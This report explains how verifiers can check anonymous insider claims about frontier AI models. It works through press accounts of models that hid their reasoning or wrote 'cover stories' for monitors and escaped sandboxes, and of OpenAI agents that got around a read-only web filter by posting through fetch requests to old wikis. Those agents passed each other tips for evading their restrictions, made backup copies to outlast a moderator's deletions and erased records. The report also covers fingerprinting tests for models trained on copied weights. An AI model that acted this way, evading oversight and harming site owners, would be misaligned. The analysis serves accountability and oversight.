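# Verifying Anonymous Insider Claims About Frontier AI Models

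## What an anonymous claim about a frontier model leaves to be checked

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. A few companies build most of them, and much of the information about a model's safety (how the company trained it, how it behaved in tests, what went wrong) is in records that only employees can open. Some employees talk to journalists, researchers or officials on condition that nobody publishes their names. An insider claim is a statement made on that condition by a current or former employee about the company's models or conduct. The developer is the company the claim is about, and the verifier is the regulator, inspectorate, auditor or independent researcher who tries to find out whether the claim is true.

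Someone verifying an anonymous claim about a frontier model usually cannot question the source in public, and the developer has good reasons not to open all its files. Intelligence services, arms inspectors and cryptographers have long worked on similar problems. For AI, two reports by the US news outlet Axios in autumn 2026 show roughly what a verifier starts with.

### Two reports about Anthropic and OpenAI

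On November 24, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said both companies hold unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They said many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely, and some want training to stop. They also described models that hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people who monitor that reasoning.

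An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even when this is costly. Neither spokesperson confirmed or denied that staff have trouble containing a particular model. On this point, Mills reports only what people said and presents no transcripts, test scores or internal documents.

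The public record supports part of the story. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that staff used heavily and that brought a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. So unreleased models stronger than the public ones exist. Anthropic's wording was milder than "far more powerful", but the two descriptions are three months apart, and in that time an unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The record also includes precedents for the statement that the newest models resist containment, such as the break-in by OpenAI agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, but no measurement of the models in question.

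The weight of the article's more than two dozen sources depends on whether they provide independent corroboration, meaning support from evidence that does not trace back to the same origin. The case would be strong if two dozen engineers had each watched a different test go wrong, but if all the sources had heard about one test at the same meeting, their accounts would be little stronger evidence than a single witness's. The article doesn't give readers enough information to tell which is closer to the truth.

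The earlier report, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026), at least contains a number. Mills wrote on September 26 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These included hijacking websites, creating message boards, trying to get past monitors and escaping a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing. Mills also cites Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's published document on tests of Claude Opus 5.5, which reports that the model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of test runs.

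The number of incidents is the rate multiplied by the number of runs, so 10,000 incidents at 1.5% require 10,000 / 0.015, or about 670,000 runs, and 50,000 incidents require about 3.3 million. Mills's sources say each company does hundreds of thousands of test runs, "or more". At 1.5%, 100,000 runs would produce 1,500 incidents and 900,000 would produce 13,500. "Tens of thousands" of incidents across two large companies is therefore not absurd.

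The calculation does not support a stronger conclusion than that. The 1.5% comes from adversarial experiments in which the model could not solve its task without leaving the sandbox. A model has less reason to try this in ordinary work, so the rate there may be far lower. But the 1.5% covers only one behaviour of one model, while the total covers many behaviours and several models, which would tend to raise the rate. The total also combines tests with real use, and failed attempts with successful ones, so a verifier who reached a different total could not tell whether the sources were wrong or had counted different things. The number of runs also comes from anonymous sources, so half of the check relies on the kind of testimony it is meant to test.

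A firmer figure for the volume of records comes from an assessment Anthropic published in September 2026 of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. For that assessment, the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts of model activity. Among that many transcripts, 10,000 incidents would mean one in about 48,000. Almost any total is possible at this scale, so a reader cannot refute the claim by arithmetic. The search does not settle the claim either, because Anthropic was looking for signs of internet access and reported no other case as severe as the four, which leaves open how many lesser episodes the transcripts contain.

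### Is the source placed to know, is the document genuine, is the claim true?

These are three separate questions, and a good answer to one of them can easily pass for an answer to another.

Even a named source can make claims that no one can yet check. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that three Anthropic researchers went public with their fears in September. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed. Anyone can confirm that both were in a position to know what their colleagues think, but the danger they warned of is a forecast, and no file at Anthropic could show today whether it is right. Fortune (2026) quoted another researcher's remark that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned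 they are". If that is right, worry grows with access, which is a reason to take well-placed sources seriously, but the remark is still one person's impression of other people's opinions.

A genuine document can also be wrong. On July 30 Anthropic published its first account of three of the incidents. It called them closer to operational failures and wrote that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it thought they were part of a simulation. By September the company thought that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence to the contrary, and that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model wrote. If someone had leaked the July analysis before publication, the document would have been authentic and its writers as well placed as anyone to explain the incidents, but its main explanation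 would still not have held up.

### What different claims leave behind

The evidence needed to check a claim depends on what kind of claim it is. Most insider claims concern a capability, a training practice, an incident or a concealment. The November report includes several of these, along with statements that can't be checked against any record, such as the fear that executives will choose profits over safety.

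**A capability** is something the model can do, and the natural way to check a claim about one is to test the model. A verifier can repeat a test if the developer has kept the right checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) saved at one moment in training. Outside tests already exist, but they rarely fit the claim. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Claude Opus 5.5 before its release to assess how far the model might speed up AI research. It had ten business days of access and used five tasks for its capability tests. METR notes that it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. The result is useful evidence about one model's research ability, but it can't show whether a different, unreleased model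 resists containment.

**A training practice** is something the developer did while making the model, such as rewarding it for passing tests on which it had cheated. The best evidence is in the training data, the code, the series of checkpoints and the compute logs, which record which chips ran which work, when and for how long. The finished model provides weaker evidence. Records may well show that a company trained a model in a certain way, but it is much harder to show that the training made the model dangerous, even for the company itself with access to all the evidence. Anthropic searched its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series for the source of the biased reasoning and found no definitive root cause.

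**An incident** tends to leave traces in more than one place. In the most serious of Anthropic's four cases, Claude Mythos 5 planted harmful code on PyPI, a public website from which programmers download most add-on software for the Python language, and 15 outside systems installed it. The owners of those systems may have their own logs, which the developer cannot alter. The developer's evidence is in its transcripts, where it can be hard to find, so a developer may sincerely deny an incident that did happen. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. Staff identified the missing transcripts only in August, while assembling material for METR. The later, much wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed.

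A concealment claim has at least three parts: something happened, the developer knew, and the developer kept quiet or said otherwise. The verifier needs dated evidence for each part, such as internal messages and drafts to compare with public statements. The break-in that Anthropic's first search missed took place in January 2026, and the company disclosed it in September. If an employee had said in early July that Anthropic was hiding the break-in, the event would have been real, but the concealment claim would have been wrong if Anthropic's account is accurate, because the company had not yet found the break-in.

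### What checking can expose

The developer holds most of the evidence for all of these claims, and asking for it risks exposing the source's identity and the developer's legitimate secrets.

Sources have reason to fear retaliation, whatever protection the law gives them. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US group that works with whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. For each case, they filled in 58 fields from interviews, press reports and academic sources, giving a range where facts were missing. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, most often harassment or unjust dismissal. Only four of the 30 (13%) sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two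 later lost it.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that the sample is strongly skewed. It contains only famous whistleblowers whose reports succeeded. Whistleblowers who stayed anonymous are less likely to appear on a list of notable ones, so the 13% is probably too low for whistleblowers in general. The retaliation figure could be too high, because famous cases may be the ones that provoked the harshest response, or too low, because people whom an employer silenced early would not appear at all. With 30 cases, the figure is best read as a sign that retaliation is common, not as an estimate of how common it is among AI researchers.

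Beri and Baker divide the work of a whistleblower programme into attracting tips and processing them, and they study only how to attract them. Processing is a substantial task. They cite figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers, though a tip without an award is not necessarily false. An AI office would have to sift technical claims in the same way, and most of the evidence would be inside the accused company.

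Processing a claim can also reveal its source. The useful measure of this risk is the anonymity set, the group of people who could be the source given everything the developer knows. For example, a developer might have 3,000 staff, of whom 200 can open the transcripts of containment tests and nine attended a meeting where a manager discussed a particular failure. A claim that the tests are going badly narrows the candidates to 200, and including a remark from the meeting narrows them to nine. If the verifier then asks for the transcript of that test, the developer can look up which of the nine had opened it.

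The verifier could instead ask for every transcript from the past year, which would reveal very little about who had talked. But those transcripts may contain customers' data, research methods and unfixed security holes. Asking for the weights is riskier still, since anyone who copies them has the model. Narrower requests expose fewer secrets but endanger the source. Much of the technical work on verification is an attempt to protect both the source and the secrets.

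### Terms from cryptography

A **hash** is a string of fixed length that a standard calculation produces from a file of any size. If anyone changes a single character of the file, the string changes, and nobody can recover the file from the string. A verifier who has the hash of a transcript can check later whether the developer has handed over that transcript unaltered.

A **commitment** is a published value that fixes a secret file or number without revealing it. One way to make one is to join the file to a long random number, hash the two together and publish the result. Without the random number, an outsider could guess a short secret, such as "yes" or "no", hash the guess and compare. When the owner reveals the file and the number, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches. A developer that had published a commitment to its test logs every week could not rewrite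 January's logs after a tip in March, although it could have written false logs in January.

A **zero-knowledge proof** shows cryptographically that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. In principle, a developer could prove, without revealing the weights, that the model behind a published commitment scored above 80% on a given test. The proof would not establish that this is the model the company's staff actually use.

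A **trusted execution environment** is a sealed part of a processor that runs a program out of reach of the machine's owner. The developer could load its model and the verifier its test, and only the score would come out. **Remote attestation** is the hardware's signed statement of which program it is running, which lets a distant verifier confirm that it is the agreed test. Both parties then have to trust the chip's maker. To check that the developer loaded the right model, the verifier can compare the hash of the loaded weights with one that the developer published earlier.

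## Staff accounts and public traces: OpenAI's agents on a German wiki, 2026

Some of the evidence about a developer's conduct lies outside the company. In spring 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, for instance by searching the web and running code) filled a nearly abandoned German website with messages to one another. Independent researchers found the messages in late August. Days later, unnamed people told Reuters that the agents were OpenAI's and that the company had known for weeks. Anyone could read the site, so outsiders could check part of this claim without OpenAI's help. The site was much less useful for checking what people inside the company knew and did.

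### From the first edits to OpenAI's acknowledgement

DseWiki is a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. It had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers think OpenAI had given its agents a timed series of research questions, with permission to read the web but not to post on it. A filter that enforces such a rule typically allows requests that fetch a page and blocks requests that send data. But some very old wiki programs accept an edit inside a fetch request, and the agents found this gap.

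*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) gives a timeline of the edits. The agents started posting on DseWiki on May 24, after making test edits on another old wiki on May 11. A human moderator noticed on June 2 and began to clean up. Traffic rose sharply on June 16, with about 13,000 edits over the next week. The agents gave each other answers, as well as advice on getting around their restrictions. On June 19 they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and they started making backup copies with names that began with ZZZ. The editing stopped on June 22, except for a final burst on July 1 and 2.

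The researchers, who call themselves the Nightingale Collective, searched for stray agents after the break-in at Hugging Face. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, what kinds of software would accept writes through fetch requests, and its list included early wikis. They then rebuilt the deleted pages from DseWiki's edit history and published them at collusion.wiki on September 4, with a tool for exploring the data.

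Seetharaman and Satter reported the findings for Reuters the same day in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, along with accounts from insiders. Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of such activity, but others in the company, including legal advisers, had resisted.

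OpenAI's spokesperson said the company could not "meaningfully respond" to a report it had not seen. Reuters and the researchers had declined to share the report, which kept OpenAI from preparing a defence but also gave it a reason not to answer. TechCrunch's *Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet* (2026) reports that the spokesperson would not say whether the agents were OpenAI's or when the company had learned of them. On September 5, OpenAI acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident", which it said it had not publicly disclosed. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* quotes the company as adding that it was "past time" to define standards for reporting such behaviour.

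The story contains four claims, each with weaker evidence than the one before: AI agents wrote the posts, the agents were OpenAI's, OpenAI knew about them, and its lawyers discouraged an investigation.

### Did AI agents write the posts?

The evidence on this point was good from the first day. Thirteen thousand edits in a week is more than one a minute. That rate shows automation, though an ordinary spam script could also reach it. The content of the posts is better evidence. When a moderator was working through the pages alphabetically, the agents moved theirs out of reach, which a spam script would not do. Many posts also dealt with the kind of narrow technical question that AI companies use to train and test their models. Since hardly anyone had used the wiki for ten years, there was little human activity to confuse with the agents'.

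Published totals differ. Seetharaman and Satter give more than 15,000 edits, while SiliconANGLE gives roughly 17,000 posts on DseWiki and 18,000 across all the sites in the report. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) puts all 18,000 on DseWiki. These differences don't affect the main point, and readers who need an exact figure can count the posts in the published data.

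Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria who hosts DseWiki, belongs to neither OpenAI nor the research group. He told Reuters that the site's operator had spent hours cleaning up after the agents. However, all of this evidence would look the same if a stranger had run AI agents on the wiki and told them to pose as OpenAI's.

### Were they OpenAI's?

The agents' usernames are the most eye-catching evidence of a link with OpenAI, but also the weakest. The agents signed their posts with more than 3,700 names, and about half, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26", suggested such a link. Anyone can type a name into a wiki, and a language model can be wrong about which company built it. The agents on DseWiki also impersonated the site's owners, according to a statement by Thomas Larsen, one of the researchers, in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*.

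People have faked traces of this kind before. In June 2024 a widely shared post on X seemed to expose a Russian troll account whose credits for OpenAI's model GPT-4o had run out. OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024) reports that the company investigated and found the message could not have come from its models. In 2026 Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, drew similar attention with posts in which agents seemed to be organising themselves. iAfrica reported that researchers traced the episode to human activity and security weaknesses.

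Network addresses are harder to fake than names, because a web server sends its reply to the address that made the request, so a visitor who gives a false address cannot normally complete the exchange. About 98.5% of the 17,000 edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a service that rents out computing power. This makes a crowd of unconnected pranksters very unlikely, but it does not show which Azure customer was responsible. OpenAI uses Azure, but so do many other organisations, and an impostor would not need a false address because almost anyone can rent a machine there.

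Microsoft's records could show that. A regulator with the power to demand them could check without contacting OpenAI, which would protect a source inside OpenAI as long as Microsoft kept the request confidential.

The visits are the strongest single piece of evidence. On June 21, the wiki's logs began to record visits from addresses on OpenAI's own network in San Francisco, with browsing patterns like a person's. Outsiders cannot rent addresses on that network, so faking the visits would have required access to it, help from an employee or a way to alter the wiki's logs. However, the visits alone show only that somebody at OpenAI looked at the site, which an employee might have done for many reasons, including curiosity.

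The editing stopped the next day. A hoaxer can easily fake a sudden stop, and a stop can also have an innocent cause, such as the end of a batch of tests. The burst of July 1 and 2 makes the evidence even harder to interpret. The Rundown AI's *Earlier OpenAI agent swarm raises fresh safety and disclosure questions* rightly notes that the order of events does not by itself establish what the company had discovered.

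These items are much stronger evidence together than alone, because a hoaxer would have had to produce them all. The hoaxer would have had to run a large number of agents on Azure for weeks, on a site that almost nobody read, and stop them within about a day of OpenAI's visit. The researchers describe the server logs as public, so a hoaxer could perhaps have watched for that visit. But the hoaxer would also have had to start about two months before July 21, when OpenAI first disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and then tell nobody all summer. By September 4 it was already very likely that the agents were OpenAI's. The company's acknowledgement the next day settled the question for DseWiki, since OpenAI had nothing to gain from a false confession.

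If OpenAI had denied it, an inspector with access to the company could still have compared the posts with OpenAI's settings for that period. Some of the posts described the agents' restrictions, including which outside addresses their filter let through, and an outsider would have struggled to guess those details.

### Evidence after publication

Publishing the data on September 4 made it easier to find more traces and to forge them. From then on, anyone could copy the agents' names, phrases and questions onto an open wiki. A match between DseWiki and another site is good evidence if the other site's text dates from before September 4, but a prankster could have copied later text from the published data.

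Volunteers started searching at once. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. Within hours of the report's release, he was sharing sites the report had not mentioned. Axios notes that most of the finds were small, much of the material had not been independently confirmed, and nobody had yet traced most of the new sites to any company.

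Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, reviewed the work of six investigators or groups. Many had searched other sites for strings of data that appeared on DseWiki at around the same time. Others compared usernames or looked for the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. In some cases they could also trace the activity to Azure addresses. One researcher counted 18 new sites and Nightingale counted 23. Reuters could not verify each find, but everyone its reporters spoke to put the number above ten.

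That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because at least some of the searchers had started from Nightingale's data, and any mistake in it could have spread to their results. The other websites' records provide better independent corroboration. For example, the University of Toronto and Vanderbilt University each run a link shortener, a service that replaces a long web address with a short one. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that Vanderbilt's public statistics page showed agents requesting one campus news link tens of thousands of times. These requests wrote the agents' data queries into a log that anyone could read. Agents also made close to 30 edits to a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July. Unconnected people run these servers, so a forger would have had to tamper with several systems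 to plant matching text dated May and June.

This is why a dated copy of the evidence matters. On the day of publication, Willison converted the researchers' data into a database and put it online, creating a second copy outside their control. If a new "agent message" turns up on DseWiki, anyone can check whether it was in the copies of September 4 and disregard it if it was not. The copies prove that the older messages existed before the rush of publicity, but not when they were written, since the dates come from the wiki's edit history, which whoever controls the server could in principle change.

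A verifier who finds such a site can do better by copying all of it before publication and depositing a hash of the copy with a third party that records the date. The verifier could then answer any later charge of tampering. An early copy also protects against loss. DseWiki's moderator had deleted many of the pages, and the researchers could restore them only because the software had kept the old versions. The agents may remove evidence too. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, traced OpenAI agents to 55 websites and found evidence that they had used unusual tactics to erase records.

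Site owners can provide records that outsiders can't see. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its systems and published the results on October 5. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) lists unapproved edits, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool and heavy traffic that "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May. But the foundation wrote only that it "believes" OpenAI operated the agents. A site owner can usually see the address a request came from, but not which customer was renting the machine that sent it.

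### What did OpenAI know, and when?

OpenAI almost certainly knew about the wiki before the researchers published. Its network addresses were in the logs from June 21, and two people told Reuters that officials knew. In its acknowledgement, OpenAI explained its silence by saying that "we have treated misalignment largely as a research question" (misalignment is behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended). It had seen the wiki activity as another example of a problem it had already described in research publications, which suggests that it had not only just heard of the activity. Forlini (2026), writing for Fortune, states that OpenAI confirmed it had known about the incident and had not reported it.

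The date when OpenAI found out is much less certain. Nightingale infers from the visits that it was in June, and US senator Blumenthal (2026) asked the company in a letter of September 9 when it had become aware. The sources said "weeks ago". June 21 was almost eleven weeks before the Reuters story, so the phrase could refer to June, but it fits early August more naturally. Both dates could be right, depending on whose knowledge counts as OpenAI's. An engineer could have shut down a misbehaving test in June, and an executive could have first heard about it in August.

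The date matters because of what OpenAI published in between. Its August 26 report on the Hugging Face breach did not mention the wiki. OpenAI's spokesperson said the two were unrelated. METR's outside inquiry into the breach could not have covered the wiki editing, because the period it examined began on June 26, four days after the editing stopped. On August 31, OpenAI answered a letter from Greg Casar, a US congressman who had asked about incidents involving its models. Mowshowitz argues that omitting the wiki from that answer amounts to a cover-up.

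Casar (2026), in a reply written two days before the wiki story broke, quotes a footnote from OpenAI's answer that mentions "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026", and complains that the company neither described nor counted them. The footnote shows that by the end of August OpenAI knew of some relevant events in those months. It might not refer to the wiki, because the agents in the Hugging Face case also first got past OpenAI's internet restrictions in May.

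Willison doubts the cover-up theory for a different reason: hiding something that was on public websites all along would make no sense. But the pages had been public for three months before any outsider reported them, so someone at OpenAI might reasonably have expected that nobody would. It may also be that nobody decided to hide anything. If staff filed the episode under research, as the company says, it may never have reached the people who handle disclosures. Dated internal records could show which explanation is right, starting with whatever OpenAI's staff wrote when they visited the wiki on June 21. The date of the incident report that OpenAI sent to the European Commission would also help, but the Commission has confirmed only that it received one.

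Verifiers should view a site like this wiki from an address that nobody can connect with the investigation. OpenAI's employees revealed their interest by opening the wiki from the company's network. If a regulator's staff had followed up a tip from their own office, the wiki's logs would have recorded the visit, and OpenAI might have guessed that someone had talked.

### Did lawyers discourage an investigation?

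The claim that OpenAI's legal team discouraged investigation of the incident is the weakest of the four, because no public trace supports or contradicts it. It relies on the accounts of the four people who spoke to Reuters, and an OpenAI spokesperson called it "false."

The four people said that legal advisers were among those who resisted efforts to *widen* an inquiry into a broader pattern of behaviour. The spokesperson denied that the legal team had discouraged investigation of *the incident*. Both statements could be true if the lawyers had accepted an inquiry into the wiki but opposed a larger one, or if the advisers worked for an outside firm. Willison calls the denial "quite narrow", which is a reason to ask OpenAI a more exact question. But companies often word their statements narrowly, and doing so is not evidence that the accusation is true.

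The claim also changed as other outlets repeated it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, wrote three days later that unnamed OpenAI employees had told Reuters that executives pressured them to keep quiet. Reuters reported less than that. Its sources are "people familiar with the matter", who may or may not be employees, and they describe officials who kept the incident quiet and colleagues who resisted a wider inquiry. A verifier who started from the later version would look for threats to staff, and could clear the company of something the original sources never alleged.

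The four accounts of the lawyers' resistance are plausible but unproven. Reuters does not say whether these people heard the lawyers directly or learned of the resistance from colleagues, or whether they include the two who said that OpenAI knew. What those two said has held up well, which suggests that Reuters had found people with real access. But many employees could have known about the wiki without hearing what a lawyer said about it.

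Any proof would probably be in emails and meeting notes, but companies can often withhold their lawyers' advice, even from a court. Few people take part in such discussions, so the anonymity set is small, and a request for particular emails could expose the source. It would be safer to request a list of every inquiry into agent behaviour that OpenAI staff proposed, opened, narrowed or closed between May and September, with the dates and the names of those who decided. The list would show whether someone proposed a wider inquiry and what became of it, and the request would not point to any one conversation.

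## Claims about how a model was trained: Huawei's Pangu and Meta's Llama 4, 2025

OpenAI's agents left traces on other people's servers, but training takes place inside the company, so outsiders have little to examine unless the company releases the model's weights. Huawei and Meta both released weights in 2025. In each case, someone who claimed to have worked on the model then anonymously accused the company of training it dishonestly. Anyone with the right skills could download the weights and look for signs of this.

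### The accusations against Pangu

On June 30, 2025, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion weights. MoE stands for "mixture of experts", a design in which parts of the model consist of many small networks, only a few of which process each word. On July 4, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), compared Pangu with Qwen-2.5 14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It found that a pattern in the two models' attention weights correlated at 0.927, and concluded that Huawei had "upcycled" Alibaba's model, which means copying its weights into a mixture-of-experts design and training the result further.

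The accusers were nearly as hard to identify as an anonymous insider. zhangxinyue (2025), writing for TMTPost, reports that the unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The author's identity matters less than a witness's would, because the argument relies on public files rather than on anyone's word.

Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, rejected the claim the next day. The lab said Huawei had not built Pangu Pro MoE by training a competitor's model further, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). HonestAGI had also found a line in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab said the code for some basic components drew on open-source work. That is a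 reasonable explanation of the copyright line, because code and weights are separate files and a company can use a rival's code to run a model whose weights it trained itself.

On July 6 a self-described employee of the lab posted an account on GitHub titled *盘古之殇* (roughly, "The Sorrow of Pangu"). The writer alleged that one group inside Huawei had repeatedly taken rivals' weights, trained them further and presented the results as its own. The writer gave three main cases: a 135-billion-weight model made from Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 110B, Pangu Pro MoE made from Qwen-2.5 14B, and a 718-billion-weight model made from DeepSeek-V3. The writer also insisted that a later 135-billion-weight model was trained from scratch on Huawei's own chips.

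To prove their identity, the writer listed managers' nicknames, internal code names and details of an office in Suzhou, including the Saturday afternoon tea. These suggest the writer had been there, but an employee who knows the office well can still be wrong about the model's weights. The writer said that part of the account came from colleagues, and showed no internal records for fear of being traced by Huawei's information security staff. The most striking allegation is secondhand. Colleagues told the writer that the group used many methods to "wash away the Qwen watermark", including deliberately training on dirty data, according to the translation in AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16* (2025).

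The account only weakly corroborates HonestAGI's paper on Pangu Pro MoE, because it appeared two days after the paper and discusses it. It also adds details about the older 135-billion-weight model that a verifier could check. The writer says the original version had 107 layers and its supposed successor only 82, and that the successor's code still used the name Qwen. Huawei allegedly supplied the successor to outside customers. If so, one of them may still have a copy that a verifier could test without asking Huawei.

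The writer announced that they were resigning and had asked Huawei to remove their name from some of the Pangu technical reports. Very few people can have done both that week, so these details may have narrowed the candidates to one person. In a later update, the writer said that they were safe but that the company was probably investigating and collecting names.

### How the fingerprint works

A language model like Pangu passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention works out which earlier words matter for the current one, using four large tables of weights known as query, key, value and output. HonestAGI's method reduces each table to one number and compares how that number changes from layer to layer:

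1. For one type of table, compute the standard deviation of its weights in every layer. This measures how widely the weights spread around their average.
2. Normalise the resulting sequence by subtracting its mean and dividing by its own standard deviation. A model whose weights are all twice as large then gives the same sequence.
3. Do the same for the other model, multiply the two normalised values for each layer, and average the products. The result is the correlation, which is 1 for sequences of identical shape and near 0 for unrelated ones.

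Suppose there are three models, A, B and C, with four layers each. B is a copy of A that someone has trained further, and C is unrelated to both.

| Layer | Spread in A | Spread in B | Spread in C | A normalised | B normalised | C normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −1.07 | −1.10 | −1.34 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.37 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.73 | 0.45 |
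| 4 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 1.60 | 1.46 | 1.34 |

For A and B, the average product is (1.17 + 0 + 0.39 + 2.34) / 4, or 0.98. B's weights are spread more widely than A's, but the spread rises and falls in the same places. For A and C, the average is (1.43 + 0 − 0.24 + 2.15) / 4, or 0.84. This is also high, even though the models are unrelated, because C's spread grows from layer to layer and A's mostly does too.

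Real models have dozens of layers, so a chance match is less likely, but shared trends are still a problem. For Pangu and Qwen-2.5 14B, Yoon and colleagues obtained 0.867 for the query tables, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output. The reported 0.927 is the average of the four.

### Why 0.927 did not settle the matter

Whether 0.927 is suspicious depends on how strongly unrelated models correlate. HonestAGI compared twelve models (66 pairs) and found that most correlations fell between 0.3 and 0.7, but those within Alibaba's Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. HonestAGI attributes this variation to shared training infrastructure and methods. If similar methods alone can produce a correlation near 0.9, a company that closely imitated Alibaba's design and training recipe might come close to 0.927 without copying any weights.

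HonestAGI tested its method on models with a known origin. The curves stayed almost the same when the chipmaker NVIDIA fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, and similar when Alibaba upcycled one of its own small models, which is the closest parallel to what Huawei allegedly did. These checks show that copying leaves a match, but not how often models match without copying. The 66 pairs, many from the same few model families, are too few to measure a false positive rate of, for example, one in a thousand.

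The choice of statistic is a further weakness, because an analyst could compare averages instead of spreads, or other parts of the model instead of attention, and one of these comparisons will look more striking than the rest. HonestAGI gives sensible reasons for choosing attention: some other weights are easy to alter, and upcycling changes the feed-forward networks, the parts that become "experts". It also reports that the feed-forward weights of Pangu and Qwen match closely. That strengthens the case, although the paper uses a single pair of Qwen models to establish how much these weights ordinarily differ.

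HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* notes that an archived copy survived. Even the anonymous employee, who believed the accusation, conceded that the analysis might not be strong enough. The match is a good reason to suspect a common origin, but no error rate was given for it. Huawei did not provide any training records to support its denial. When the lab's director left Huawei in 2026, DIGITIMES's *Huawei PanguLM lead exits, reviving model controversy* still had only the allegations and the denial to report.

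### Tests with known error rates

A better method was available five months before the dispute. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) tests the hypothesis that two models began training from separate random weights. The test generates artificial copies of each model that would have been just as likely under that hypothesis. If the models are independent, there is no reason to expect the real pair to be more alike than pairs made with the copies. If the real pair is more alike than all of 99 such pairs, the p-value (the chance of a result this extreme when the models are independent) is 1 in 100. Among 210 pairs drawn from 21 open models, the test identified every related pair. Its guarantee depends on assumptions about the models' architecture and training, which a second version relaxes.

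Zhang (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, also computes a p-value but looks mainly at the embeddings, a table that gives each word or word fragment its own row of *n* numbers. If one model descends from another, its columns should be the other's columns, perhaps in a different order. Zhang finds the rotation that best turns one table into the other and scores how close it comes to a pure reordering. The score, *c*, is *n* for an exact copy. For independent models, the chance of reaching *c* with any given reordering shrinks roughly as e^(−*c*²/2). There are *n*! possible reorderings and the method picks the best one, so Zhang multiplies by *n*!:

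ln *p* ≤ ln(*n*!) − *c*²/2

One of Zhang's experiments resembles the Pangu case, since Pangu and Qwen divide text into words and fragments differently. Zhang took a small Qwen model with *n* = 896, discarded its embeddings, switched it to a different way of dividing text and trained it further. For this model ln(*n*!) is about 5,199, so *c* must exceed roughly 102 for the formula to give any evidence. After training on 1.64 billion words and fragments, *c* was 94.5 and the test gave no evidence. After 12 billion, *c* was 325.9, which puts *p* below 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁰.

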